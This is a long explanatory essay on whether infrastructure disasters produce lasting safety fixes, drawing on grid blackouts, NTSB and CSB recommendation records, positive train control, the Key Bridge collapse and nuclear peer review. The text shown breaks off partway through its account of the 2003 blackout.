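# Whether major infrastructure incidents have reliably produced lasting hardening

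## The claim and how it can be tested

Power grids, railways, airlines, nuclear plants and large computing services occasionally fail badly enough to disrupt whole regions. An official inquiry usually follows, then recommendations and some promise of reform. Engineers use the word hardening for changes that help a system withstand a shock, such as a heated enclosure around a sensor, a better alarm in a control room, or a rule on how close trees may grow to a power line. Hardening is lasting if it reaches the whole system, is still in force years later, and works when the same stress returns. Whether major incidents reliably produce lasting hardening depends a good deal on which version of the claim is meant.

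In its strong form, the claim is that each disaster prompts the repairs it calls for. The system may fail somewhere new, but the same failure does not recur and the damage does not keep growing. Grid officials come close to making this claim at anniversaries. For example, ReliabilityFirst's *Video Highlights 20 Years of Reliability Progress following 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2023) describes the August 2003 blackout, which affected 50 million people, the federal law and mandatory standards that followed, and a grid that is now more reliable.

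In its weak form, the claim is only that disasters raise the chance of a fix. The 2003 blackout fits this version. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) points out that draft bills for mandatory grid standards existed as early as 1998, and that the blackout supplied much of the political pressure behind the law Congress passed in 2005. On that reading, the disaster sped up a reform that was already in draft. Faster reform is useful, but the weak claim is compatible with long delays, partial repairs and a repeat of the same failure.

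Anyone judging how bad the next failure could be needs to know which claim holds. If the strong claim is true, past losses give a rough upper limit on future ones, and a regulator can reasonably wait for failures to reveal weak points. If only the weak claim holds, the next failure could be worse than any on record, and a known weakness may survive several disasters. The same question applies to cloud software and AI components, which operators may replace before anyone has finished investigating how they failed.

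### How power grids fail, and who oversees them

Power grids have a long record of large failures and public inquiries, which is hard to follow without a few technical terms. The alternating current in a North American grid completes 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe), and this frequency holds steady only while generation matches demand. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US energy regulator FERC, compares frequency to the water level in a tank, with generation flowing in and demand flowing out. When a large power station drops out, frequency falls. The momentum of heavy spinning turbines slows the fall, and automatic controls on the remaining generators then raise their output. If that is not enough, relays cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. This is called load shedding, and operators can also order it manually, as they did on a record scale in Texas in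 February 2021.

Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure, varies from place to place, so operators have to manage it locally. It can collapse uncontrollably if it falls too low, and current can arc across insulation if it rises too high. Lines, generators and other equipment therefore have protection settings, which are thresholds at which a device disconnects the equipment to prevent damage. Each disconnection protects that equipment, but it also pushes power onto neighbouring lines or leaves the grid short of generation. This may push the next piece of equipment past its own threshold, and a failure that spreads this way is called a cascade.

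The main defence is a planning rule called N-1, which requires the grid to be able to lose its most important single generator or line at any time without overloading what remains. After such a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to make the system able to survive another. Some areas, such as dense cities, plan for two or three losses at once. The rule works for components that fail one at a time, but it protects much less well against a cold spell or a shared design fault that disables dozens of power stations in the same hour.

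Four organisations recur in the history of these failures. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the US bulk power system, which excludes local distribution. It approves reliability standards, the written rules for planning and running the grid, but Congress did not give it the power to write them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that began as a voluntary association of utilities after a blackout in 1965, writes the standards and enforces them with six regional bodies. The standards have had legal force since 2007. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the flow of power to more than 27 million customers, who account for about 90% of the state's demand. The state's utility commission and legislature oversee it. In Europe, ENTSO-E brings together 40 transmission operators from 36 countries, with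 a mandate under EU law to coordinate their shared system.

None of these bodies promises that blackouts will stop. FERC staff write that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts in 2005 and that nobody can guarantee against them.

### The learning loop

The learning loop is the sequence of steps between a failure and a lasting repair. The failure might be, for example, a gas-fired power station shutting down in a cold spell because a pressure sensor has frozen.

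1. The incident comes to light when the owner reports the shutdown. The loop never starts if nobody does, and ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) puts under-reporting at the head of its list of symptoms of a failure to learn.
2. An investigation finds the frozen sensor and asks why it had no heater. It fails if it stops at the sensor and never reaches the decision to leave it unheated.
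3. A recommendation follows, say to heat and insulate exposed instruments. It fails if the investigators merely attach the new disaster to something they already wanted.
4. A regulator or company board turns the recommendation into a rule or decision. Worries about cost, political opposition or plain bureaucratic delay can stop it here.
5. Someone pays. This step fails easily when the company that must buy the heaters is not the one that bears the cost of a blackout.
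6. Crews install the heaters at every station with the same weakness. The usual failure is to fix only the station that froze.
7. Inspectors check that the heaters work, and staff maintain them. The step fails when an inspector ticks off the heater's existence without testing it, or when upkeep lapses after a few mild winters.

The steps do not always come in this order. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, writing for The Society Pages, sorted official responses to disasters into five patterns, and only one of them amounts to learning: a thorough investigation that leads to a change based on its findings. His example is NASA's closer inspection of heat shields after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. In the other patterns, the policy changes before anyone has investigated, the investigation is a formality, the changes have little to do with its findings, or a careful report leads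 to nothing. As an example of the first of these, the US government launched its Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the commission to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001. Birkland (2009) argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that many "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to prove that someone in authority has done something. A published report with a long list of recommendations is therefore weak evidence that an investigation led to change.

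Even honest effort at each step can add up to a poor result, because the steps depend on one another. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided the process inside an organisation into 11 steps and four stages, and asked Dutch safety professionals how well their own employers performed each one. They analysed 303 complete answers from seven sectors. Some 65% of respondents thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% thought it planned its response well, 51% thought it carried out the plan well, and 38% thought it evaluated the results well. Multiplying these gives

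0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076,

so that, on the researchers' reckoning, organisations use less than a tenth of what they could learn.

That figure is uncertain. The multiplication treats the four stages as independent, but an organisation that investigates well probably evaluates well too. If the same organisations did well at every stage, the share completing the whole loop could be as high as 38%. The figure also rests on the opinions of people who often run the investigations themselves. The evidence for where the loss occurs seems stronger than the evidence for its size. Respondents named evaluation as the main bottleneck more often than any other step, and many commented that their employers checked whether a remedy had been carried out, not whether it worked. In case studies at three companies, Drupsteen and colleagues found nobody evaluating whether a fix had prevented further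 incidents. A JPT paper on the oil and gas industry also places the main loss in carrying out fixes and evaluating their effect.

### Four tests of a fix

The same four questions apply to any disaster: whether anyone adopted a fix (adoption), whether it reached every place that needed it (coverage), whether it was still in force ten years later (endurance), and whether it worked when the same stress returned (performance). The weak claim requires only that adoption becomes more likely after a disaster, while the strong claim requires the answer to all four questions to be yes nearly every time.

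Evidence is progressively harder to find for adoption, coverage, endurance and performance. Adoption can be checked in public laws, standards and company announcements, but checking coverage requires inspections. Checking endurance requires someone to look again after a decade, when most of the officials involved have probably moved on. Performance is the hardest to observe because the stress must return in the same place at about the same strength while the fix is still there, and someone must estimate what would have happened without it.

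*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair in the same area and on average 16 years apart. Risk management had improved by the second event in 71% of the pairs, which gives the weak claim some support. Damage fell in 20 pairs, but in 18 of those the second event was no stronger than the first. When the second event was much stronger, damage was almost always greater, because the event exceeded what the levees and reservoirs could handle.

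Jakarta's floods show how hard it is to tell whether losses fell because of better preparation or milder weather. A flood in 2007 killed 79 people and did €1.3 billion of direct damage; another in 2013 killed 38 and did €0.76 billion. In between, the authorities had mapped flood risks, trained residents and set up a national disaster agency. But the 2013 flood was also smaller, of a size expected once in 30 years rather than once in 50. Some of the improvement was therefore due to the weather, and two floods are too few to determine how much.

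In a more recent example from the electricity sector, NERC (2025) reported that operators ordered no load shedding during two significant winter storms in 2024. It partly credited work on power stations that followed recommendations and rules from NERC and FERC. This is the right kind of evidence because the cold returned after the work was done. Its strength depends on whether the 2024 storms strained the same power stations as much as the earlier storms did.

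A period without a disaster is even weaker evidence. ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*, a 2003 trade-press report, described the system that followed the 1965 blackout as one that "worked reasonably well for 37 years" and then failed. That description is generous, because the blackouts FERC lists for those years include one that hit nine million people in New York in 1977 and another that hit 7.5 million in the West in August 1996. A period without major blackouts can also occur by chance. If blackouts of a given size strike independently, on average once in 25 years, the probability of going 20 years without one is e^(−20/25), or about 45%, even if the grid has not improved.

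### Famous disasters and complete lists

The choice of cases can mislead as badly as a quiet spell. Famous disasters attract both reformers and researchers, so a sample of them will show more reform than disasters in general produce. The opposite bias arises because people remember a repeated failure as proof that nobody learned, while a fix that works leaves no event to remember. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

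One way to avoid picking only the disasters that led to change is to list disasters by physical size first, then look at what followed. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, did this for Swiss floods between 1848 and 2020. They found 13 major floods, of which three (in 1868, 1987 and 2005) contributed to a fundamental change in flood policy. That is a rate of about one in four, but a historian who looked only at those three would conclude that floods transform policy. The rate for fixes of any kind must be higher, because the study did not count minor legal adjustments such as those that followed the 1910 flood.

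Glaus and colleagues conclude that such a change requires both a large flood and a group already pressing for reform. The second requirement is harder to establish from 13 cases. The three floods that changed policy were also the three costliest, so cost alone could distinguish them from the rest, and the evidence that political groundwork mattered comes from the historical narrative. That narrative is plausible, and it resembles the American case, in which bills were already pending when the blackout happened.

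A comparison across countries supports the weak claim less than one might expect. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster*, compared natural disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in national policy on disaster risk. Sixty-three countries reported progress, but countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not report more of it, and if anything reported slightly less. Japan's score did not change in the period that included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, while Chile, which also suffered exceptional losses, recorded the second-largest improvement. Governments scored themselves on a five-point scale for disaster policy in general, so the scores could easily miss a tighter rule for one industry. The result is evidence against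 the general claim that disasters lead to reform, but it does not rule out that particular sectors learn well from them.

Cities respond somewhat more, though narrowly. In *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities reported. Disasters had a limited effect overall. Cities tended to take measures after recent disasters, while earlier disasters had no effect, even though the study looked back only five years. Cities in regions with more disasters also took fewer measures against types of hazard that had not struck recently. Counts of reported measures are evidence of adoption, but not of coverage, endurance or performance.

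## What happens to recommendations in aviation, railways, bridges and nuclear power

Transport accidents are better documented than self-reported disaster policies because some countries have a permanent body that investigates accidents, names who should make each repair and follows up for years. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

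### How a standing investigator works

Congress set up the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that Congress wanted an investigator independent of the department because the department runs and regulates much of the transport system, so an accident may reveal its own failings. The NTSB makes recommendations and publishes what becomes of them, but it has no power to write safety rules or ground aircraft.

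The companies involved in an accident usually supply technical help, while the NTSB's staff write the analysis. One example is the inquiry into the container ship Dali, which lost power and brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), investigators restored the ship's electrical system to its configuration on the night. After two days the low-voltage supply failed without any alarm. They attached power analysers, recorded another failure a few days later and traced it to a breaker that had opened unexpectedly. The shipbuilder's engineers then found a loose signal wire, and disconnecting it on purpose reproduced the blackout. A label sleeve fitted too far along the wire during construction had stopped the wire from going fully into its terminal.

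The NTSB sends each recommendation to whoever can act on it, in this case including the maker of the terminal block, the shipbuilder and the ship's operator. Each recommendation has a number and a public file. The recipient writes back, the NTSB grades the reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and the letters continue until the NTSB closes the file. The NTSB defines a file closed as acceptable as one where the recipient's response indicates that it has completed the action. This is good evidence that the recipient made the change, but weaker evidence that the change lasted or worked.

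### How many recommendations take effect

The NTSB's usual figure is that recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. A number that steady is probably a running total, which a single year can hardly move. It also leaves out everything still open. The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations, so the share carried out so far is nearer to

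0.82 × 13,000 / 15,700 ≈ 68%.

Recent annual figures overstate success because they omit refused recommendations that are still open, even after years. The annual report counts 113 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 12 as unacceptable, while the NTSB web page *Safety Recommendations* gives 67 and 9. Either pair implies a success rate of about 90%. But at the end of 2025, another 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with replies that the NTSB considered unacceptable. Of these, 62 were addressed to the road vehicle regulator, 60 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and 38 to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA).

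Following one batch of recommendations from the start avoids this problem. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) examined all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, recipients had satisfied the NTSB on 80 of them, or 43%. The NTSB had closed 29 because it found the response unacceptable and nine for other reasons, and 69 remained open.

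The closed recommendations took a median of 1,463 days, or four years. This understates the typical wait because it excludes the slowest cases, which are still open. Roggow's groupings imply that about 79 of the 187 recommendations were closed within 1,766 days (4.8 years). The other 58% or so took longer or remain open, and every open one was already older than 1,766 days.

Cost is a common reason for refusal. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed 1,396 recommendations to the FAA since 2000 and found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. The word "cost" appears in the correspondence on 90 of the recommendations where the NTSB judged the FAA's response unacceptable. The FAA must show that an expensive rule is worth its cost before issuing it, but the NTSB can recommend one without doing so.

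The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates serious chemical releases in much the same way, and it cannot issue fines. The CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) counts 902 of 1,025 recommendations (88%) as closed by September 2025, and the CSB's count a year later was 932 of 1,061. Both counts include refused recommendations as well as accepted ones. The CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* from January 2017 shows that 523 of 599 closed recommendations (87%) ended in acceptable action and 23 in refusal or no response. The four investigations the CSB finished in its 2025 financial year took between 365 and 465 days, but closing a recommendation can take far longer. In Chemical Processing's *Chemical Safety Board*, the CSB's head of recommendations said that one of the cases it closed out in 2024 dated from 2001.

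The CSB has also tried to find out whether fixes last. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* (2007) criticised it for never checking on recommendations after closing them. The CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* now lists three surveys of whether recipients of major recommendations still follow them.

This kind of follow-up requires the investigating agency to keep existing, which is not certain for the CSB. It is down to two of its five members, and AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reported in May 2026 that a single remaining member could not approve reports or recommendations. The White House has asked Congress six times to close the agency, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*. Congress has refused so far.

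### Aviation: orders that reach the whole fleet

Aviation's main advantage is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding FAA order that requires every owner of a given type of aircraft to inspect it, modify it or stop flying it by a set date. The duty stays with the aircraft when it is sold, and owners must keep a record of compliance. The FAA can therefore apply a finding about one aircraft to all others of its type, and inspectors can check years later whether owners complied.

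On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 aircraft of the same type until their operators inspected the panels. The FAA approved an inspection method on 24 January, and the aircraft began flying again two days later. The NTSB completed its investigation on 24 June 2025, almost 18 months after the accident. It found that workers had opened the panel at the factory without making the required record, and that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

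The directive dealt with the panels quickly. Faults in Boeing's factory procedures and in the FAA's oversight take longer to correct, and the NTSB issued 19 new recommendations about these and other problems. Speed also depends on the cost of the remedy. When the NTSB asked in 2017 for urgent action on unsafe wiring in Piper PA-31T aircraft, the FAA issued a directive within about six weeks, judging by Roggow's dates. But after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the FAA took until 2008 to require airlines to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable, and it gave them roughly nine more years to convert existing aircraft.

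Safety rules leave the largest gaps outside the large airlines. A regional jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway, killing 49 people. The FAA carried out most of the NTSB's 11 recommendations, but it required cockpit warnings of such mistakes only on commercial airliners, not on other aircraft for hire. Featherston and colleagues also describe a 2016 recommendation that charter and air-taxi operators install flight data recorders. Later accidents, which killed at least 19 people, have prompted the NTSB to repeat it five times. Recorders might not have saved them, but the case shows how long a known gap can persist when a rule covers only part of an industry.

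Flying has still become much safer over the long run. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a factor of about 39. Better engines, simulators and navigation account for some of this, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of accident investigation. The figures also stop before 2025, when a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people. Even so, the risk fell over five decades while traffic grew enormously, which is hard to explain if the industry was forgetting its lessons as fast as it learned them.

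### Railways: 50 years to install a known remedy

Positive train control is equipment that tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. The NTSB began recommending an early form of it in 1970, after a head-on collision between two trains killed four people in Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969. For the next 38 years, railways installed such systems on some routes, and the FRA studied the idea without requiring it nationally. The main obstacle was cost. When the FRA wrote a rule in 2010, it estimated that the costs over 20 years would be about 20 times the safety benefits.

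On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver who had been sending text messages passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Thirty-four days later, more than a year before the NTSB finished its report, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control. But the evidence for it had been accumulating since 1969, and as with the 2003 blackout, the disaster helped people who already had a remedy.

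The law set a deadline of the end of 2015. The railways were not going to meet it, so Congress moved it to 2018 and allowed extensions to 2020. In the meantime, eight people died when a train took a curve too fast in Philadelphia in 2015, and three more died in a similar derailment in Washington state in 2017. On 29 December 2020 the FRA announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of route that required it. By then the NTSB had investigated more than 150 accidents since 1969 that it thought such equipment could have prevented. Those accidents killed over 300 people.

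The fix now covers every line named in the law, though these make up only about two-fifths of the national network. It should remain effective because the equipment acts when a driver forgets to. But it doesn't prevent collisions with vehicles on level crossings or derailments caused by overheated wheel bearings, such as the 2023 derailment of a train carrying toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio.

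Success with one mandate does not seem to have made the regulator quick to act on other recommendations. The trade-press article *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the FRA had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. That rate is much worse than the average for NTSB recommendations overall, which suggests that positive train control needed a mandate from Congress.

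### Bridges: a rule for new ones only

On 9 May 1980 a freighter hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida during a storm, and 35 people died when the span fell. The NTSB's investigation eventually led to a method for calculating how likely a ship is to bring down a given bridge. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published it in 1991. In simplified form, the expected number of collapses a year is

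AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF,

where N is the number of ships passing each year, PA the chance that a ship goes off course, PG the chance that a stray ship hits a pier, PC the chance that the impact brings the bridge down, and PF a factor that shrinks as protection around the piers improves. Engineers do this for each size of ship and each exposed pier, then add up the results. For a critical bridge, the limit is one collapse in 10,000 years.

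In 1994 the Federal Highway Administration began requiring this assessment for new bridges. AASHTO only advised owners to assess existing ones, in 1991 and again in 2009. Assessing existing bridges remained voluntary even after barges brought down parts of two more, in Texas in 2001 and Oklahoma in 2002, killing 22 people in total.

The Key Bridge opened in 1977, so the requirement did not apply to it. Ships calling at Baltimore grew much larger over the following decades, which in particular raised the probability that a collision would collapse the bridge. When the Dali struck a pier, the force was more than four times the sideways load the pier could withstand. Six road workers died, and the NTSB puts the cost of a replacement at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

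After the collapse, the NTSB did the calculation that Maryland had not done and found an annual risk of roughly one in 340, almost 30 times the limit. Over 50 years, that amounts to about a 14% chance. Maryland had ready access to the relevant knowledge, since its highway administration had sat on the committee that prepared the 2009 guidance.

Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, replied that the bridge had passed every federal safety assessment for 30 years, as FreightWaves' *NTSB faults Maryland in Key Bridge collapse* reported. This is compatible with the NTSB's finding, because routine inspections look for cracks, corrosion and other deterioration, and a bridge in good repair can still collapse if a modern container ship hits it.

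Maryland was not unusual. In March 2025 the NTSB identified 68 older bridges, with 30 owners, that lacked an assessment based on recent ship traffic. The NTSB stressed that this meant the owners had not worked out the risk, not that the bridges would collapse. Between 2002 and 2023, large ships hit 40 of 176 US bridges over waterways that ocean-going ships use.

The NTSB urged each owner by name to do the calculation. Eight months later, according to its final report, the agency had replies covering all 68 bridges. Thirteen owners had finished, and another 14 had started or were hiring consultants. Of the 13, eight found that their bridges were below the limit and five found at least one above it, including both spans of Maryland's Chesapeake Bay Bridge. Four of those five planned to draw up measures to reduce the risk, and the fifth already had a rehabilitation project under way.

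This is quick progress on a calculation that owners had been free to do since 1991. But a calculation costs far less than building rock islands or massive concrete bumpers around piers, and most owners with a bridge over the limit had so far said only that they intended to make a plan.

### Nuclear power: peer review and portable pumps

Eighteen months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but no effective warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake.

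The US nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each site about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the utilities' chief executives when they meet as a group, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO also circulates reports of minor events so that staff at one plant can learn from a near miss at another. It has no legal power to close a plant, but it can put serious pressure on the owner. In 1988 it sent the board of Peach Bottom's owner a scathing assessment of the plant, where operators had been found asleep, and the company's top executives soon left.

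A typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to INPO, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after 1979 and owners had a strong financial motive to keep their plants running. The system has also missed serious problems. Years of peer reviews and federal inspections did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

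INPO was a response to human error, but the Fukushima accident in March 2011 raised the problem of how to cool a reactor when a natural disaster disables both the grid connection and the backup generators. A year later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered every plant to keep portable pumps, generators and hoses for this purpose. The industry also stocked two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more equipment to any plant within 24 hours. Most plants had complied with the order by the end of 2016.

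The commission turned the order into a permanent rule in 2019, so these measures do well on adoption and endurance. Their coverage is more debatable because a majority of the commission voted to remove a draft requirement that they withstand the larger floods and earthquakes that new studies had found possible at some sites.

There has been no real test of how the portable pumps perform. A windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid in August 2020, but the plant's permanent diesel generators started and supplied it with power. The pumps probably make a meltdown less likely, though the evidence comes from drills and engineering analysis.

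### What the durable cases share

Independent investigation does not explain why some fixes lasted and others stalled. The NTSB investigated the Darien and Sunshine Skyway disasters, and its findings were sound, yet trains kept colliding for decades and the Key Bridge had no adequate protection. Investigation seems necessary for finding the right remedy, but it cannot get that remedy installed.

The more durable fixes also apply to equipment already in service, and someone who can penalize the owner keeps checking them. An airworthiness directive meets both conditions. Positive train control met neither on a national scale until 2008, when Congress gave the railways a deadline and the FRA the power to fine them for missing it. INPO returns every two years and relies on embarrassment and insurance premiums, with a federal regulator behind it. Repeated checking matters because good practice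 can decay unnoticed, as it did at NASA between the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Owners of older bridges received only advice, and no one checked whether they had followed it.

These are a handful of well-known cases, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The bridge owners' replies in 2025 also complicate it, because the owners acted on a recommendation that had no legal force. Perhaps being named in public after a catastrophe is enough to make owners do an inexpensive study. It should become clear over the next few years whether they will also undertake expensive construction.

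Aviation is an imperfect model for other sectors because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so one repair fits them all, and because the industry has had enough accidents to learn from. The FAA could ground 171 aircraft with one order because they all had the same panel, while each of the 68 bridges needs its own calculation and probably its own protection. Standardisation makes it much easier to apply a fix everywhere, but it isn't essential. US nuclear plants vary a good deal in design, and their operators still learned from minor failures at one another's plants.

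The point about frequency is weaker. Railways had more than 150 preventable accidents to learn from and still took decades to act, and ships struck 40 bridges without prompting a national programme of assessments. Aviation itself had ample warning of the 2025 collision near Washington. The NTSB later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport were within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases they were much closer. The FAA had access to the data and did not act on it. The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the collision, and in the summer of 2026 it complained that many serious safety gaps remained and that Congress had gone into recess without passing a final bill.

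## North American blackouts of 1965, 1977 and 2003: from voluntary to binding rules

The North American electricity industry took about as long as the railways to move from advice to binding rules. After a huge blackout in 1965, utilities agreed on common rules for running the grid, but nobody could fine a US company for breaking them until 2007. In between, New York City lost power twice more, in 1977 and 2003. Some of the repairs made after 1965 worked well in 1977, but other known weaknesses remained after several investigations, with trees growing under power lines among the most persistent.

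### 1965: utilities write their own rules

At 5:16 p.m. on 9 November 1965, a backup relay at the Beck hydroelectric plant in Ontario disconnected one of five lines carrying power from Niagara towards Toronto. The relay was set to act well below the line's capacity, and the system's operators did not know the setting. The other four lines took on the extra power and tripped within about two and a half seconds. Roughly 1,500 megawatts (MW) that had been serving Canada then reversed direction and surged into New York State. Within four seconds the regional grid had split into isolated areas, some badly short of generation.

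The 1965 blackout reached about 30 million people across 80,000 square miles and lasted up to 13 hours. President Johnson ordered an investigation the same day, and the Federal Power Commission (1965), FERC's predecessor, reported to him 27 days later.

New York City's power system collapsed about 12 minutes after the first relay acted. Con Edison, the city's utility, had some 1,100 MW of spare capacity on its running generators, but steam plants cannot raise their output that quickly. Its operator had the authority to cut off some customers, or to cut the ties to neighbouring utilities that were draining the city's power. He had no standing instructions on when to do either, and he hesitated. The Federal Power Commission thought that cutting off some customers in time would probably have saved the city from a total blackout.

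The commission made 19 recommendations. It asked utilities to strengthen the links between their systems, plan jointly, check relay settings often, install emergency power at their plants and consider load shedding. It could not order any of this, because Congress had given it no responsibility for the reliability of the interstate grid. In its last recommendation, it noted only that new legislation was "under active consideration". In 1967 it proposed a reliability law, but Congress did not pass it.

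Utilities organised themselves instead. Those in the Northeast formed a regional council in early 1966 to coordinate planning and operation, and similar councils covered the whole contiguous United States by 1970. Utilities formed NERC as a national body in 1968. Its members voted on the rules, and a company that failed an audit had no duty to correct the problem.

Con Edison still made substantial changes. In 1967 it introduced automatic load shedding, which could cut up to half of its demand in five steps as the frequency fell. It also installed diesel generators and gas turbines so that its power stations could shut down safely and restart without outside help.

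### 1977: New York fails again

Ten years later these measures had a severe test. *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978), a report by staff of the federal regulator, FERC, reconstructs the events. Lightning struck two major lines north of the city at 8:37 p.m. on 13 July, and two more at 8:55. Because of faulty equipment and a design error, several lines that should have stayed in service or returned to it did not, and a nuclear reactor producing 883 MW had to shut down. The remaining ties to other utilities made up the shortfall, but two were now seriously overloaded.

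The system held in this state for 23 minutes, which was enough time to disconnect some customers and relieve the overload. The senior dispatcher at the New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's utilities, repeatedly told Con Edison's operator to do so, but the operator did not. He later testified that he had not gone through an actual load-shedding or voltage-reduction procedure since the company installed the controls.

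At 9:19 another overloaded line failed, probably because it had sagged into a tree. Ten minutes later Con Edison had lost its last connection to the outside, with 5,981 MW of demand and only 4,282 MW of generation. The automatic load shedding then started. The gap to close was

5,981 − 4,282 = 1,699 MW,

and by FERC's estimate the equipment cut between 1,440 and 2,200 MW within ten seconds. That might have been enough, but voltage swings on the city's network, with its unusually long underground cables, tripped a generator supplying 844 MW. Other generators followed, and by 9:36 the whole system was dead. Between eight and nine million people lost power, looting broke out, and full restoration took almost 26 hours, about twice as long as in 1965.

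Some of the repairs made after the 1965 blackout worked when a similar stress returned 12 years later. In 1965, Con Edison had temporarily lost 1,500 MW of generating capacity because bearings burned out when the oil pumps lost power. In 1977, the new diesel generators all ran, and the plants shut down undamaged. The 1965 blackout had also stranded more than 600,000 subway passengers, whereas FERC found no stranded trains in 1977. The subway comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the second blackout came well after the evening rush hour.

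The load-shedding reform failed because the manual version depended on an operator who had never practised it, and the automatic version did not suit the network. A Con Edison study had also encouraged false confidence by calculating that lightning would knock out two double-circuit lines in the same storm only once in 1,300 years. The figure assumed good electrical grounding at the towers, but the company did not plan to measure grounding at every tower until after the blackout.

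The FERC staff mainly blamed operating failures and complacency at all levels of Con Edison. They recommended better training, regular tests of emergency equipment, lower power imports during thunderstorms and automatic load shedding when a tie became overloaded. They also suggested considering federal licences for operators of major power systems. But they saw no need for the larger institutional changes that other investigators wanted, such as a state takeover of New York's transmission network. Most of the remedies were for Con Edison to carry out, though federal staff also asked utilities elsewhere in the country to examine themselves and report to their regional councils.

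### 2003: an hour to act, seven minutes to collapse

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the local system was still secure at 3:05 p.m. and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the one that happened next.

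MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, relied on a computer model for warnings of dangerous line losses. Around 1 p.m. an analyst corrected a data error in the model but forgot to switch its automatic runs back on before going to lunch. At 1:31 a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shut down. Shortly after 2:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed, and no operator realised until 3:42.

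By then, contact with overgrown trees had begun to trip the main 345-kilovolt (kV) lines. The first tripped at 3:05, the second at 3:32 and a third soon afterwards. The key lines were within their normal ratings, but the trees were too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the rest of the network, including smaller 138-kV lines that began failing at about 3:39.

By around 3:46, when FirstEnergy and its neighbours started to grasp the danger, the only possible remedy was to cut at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's load. Nobody made the cut, though it may already have been too late for it to work.

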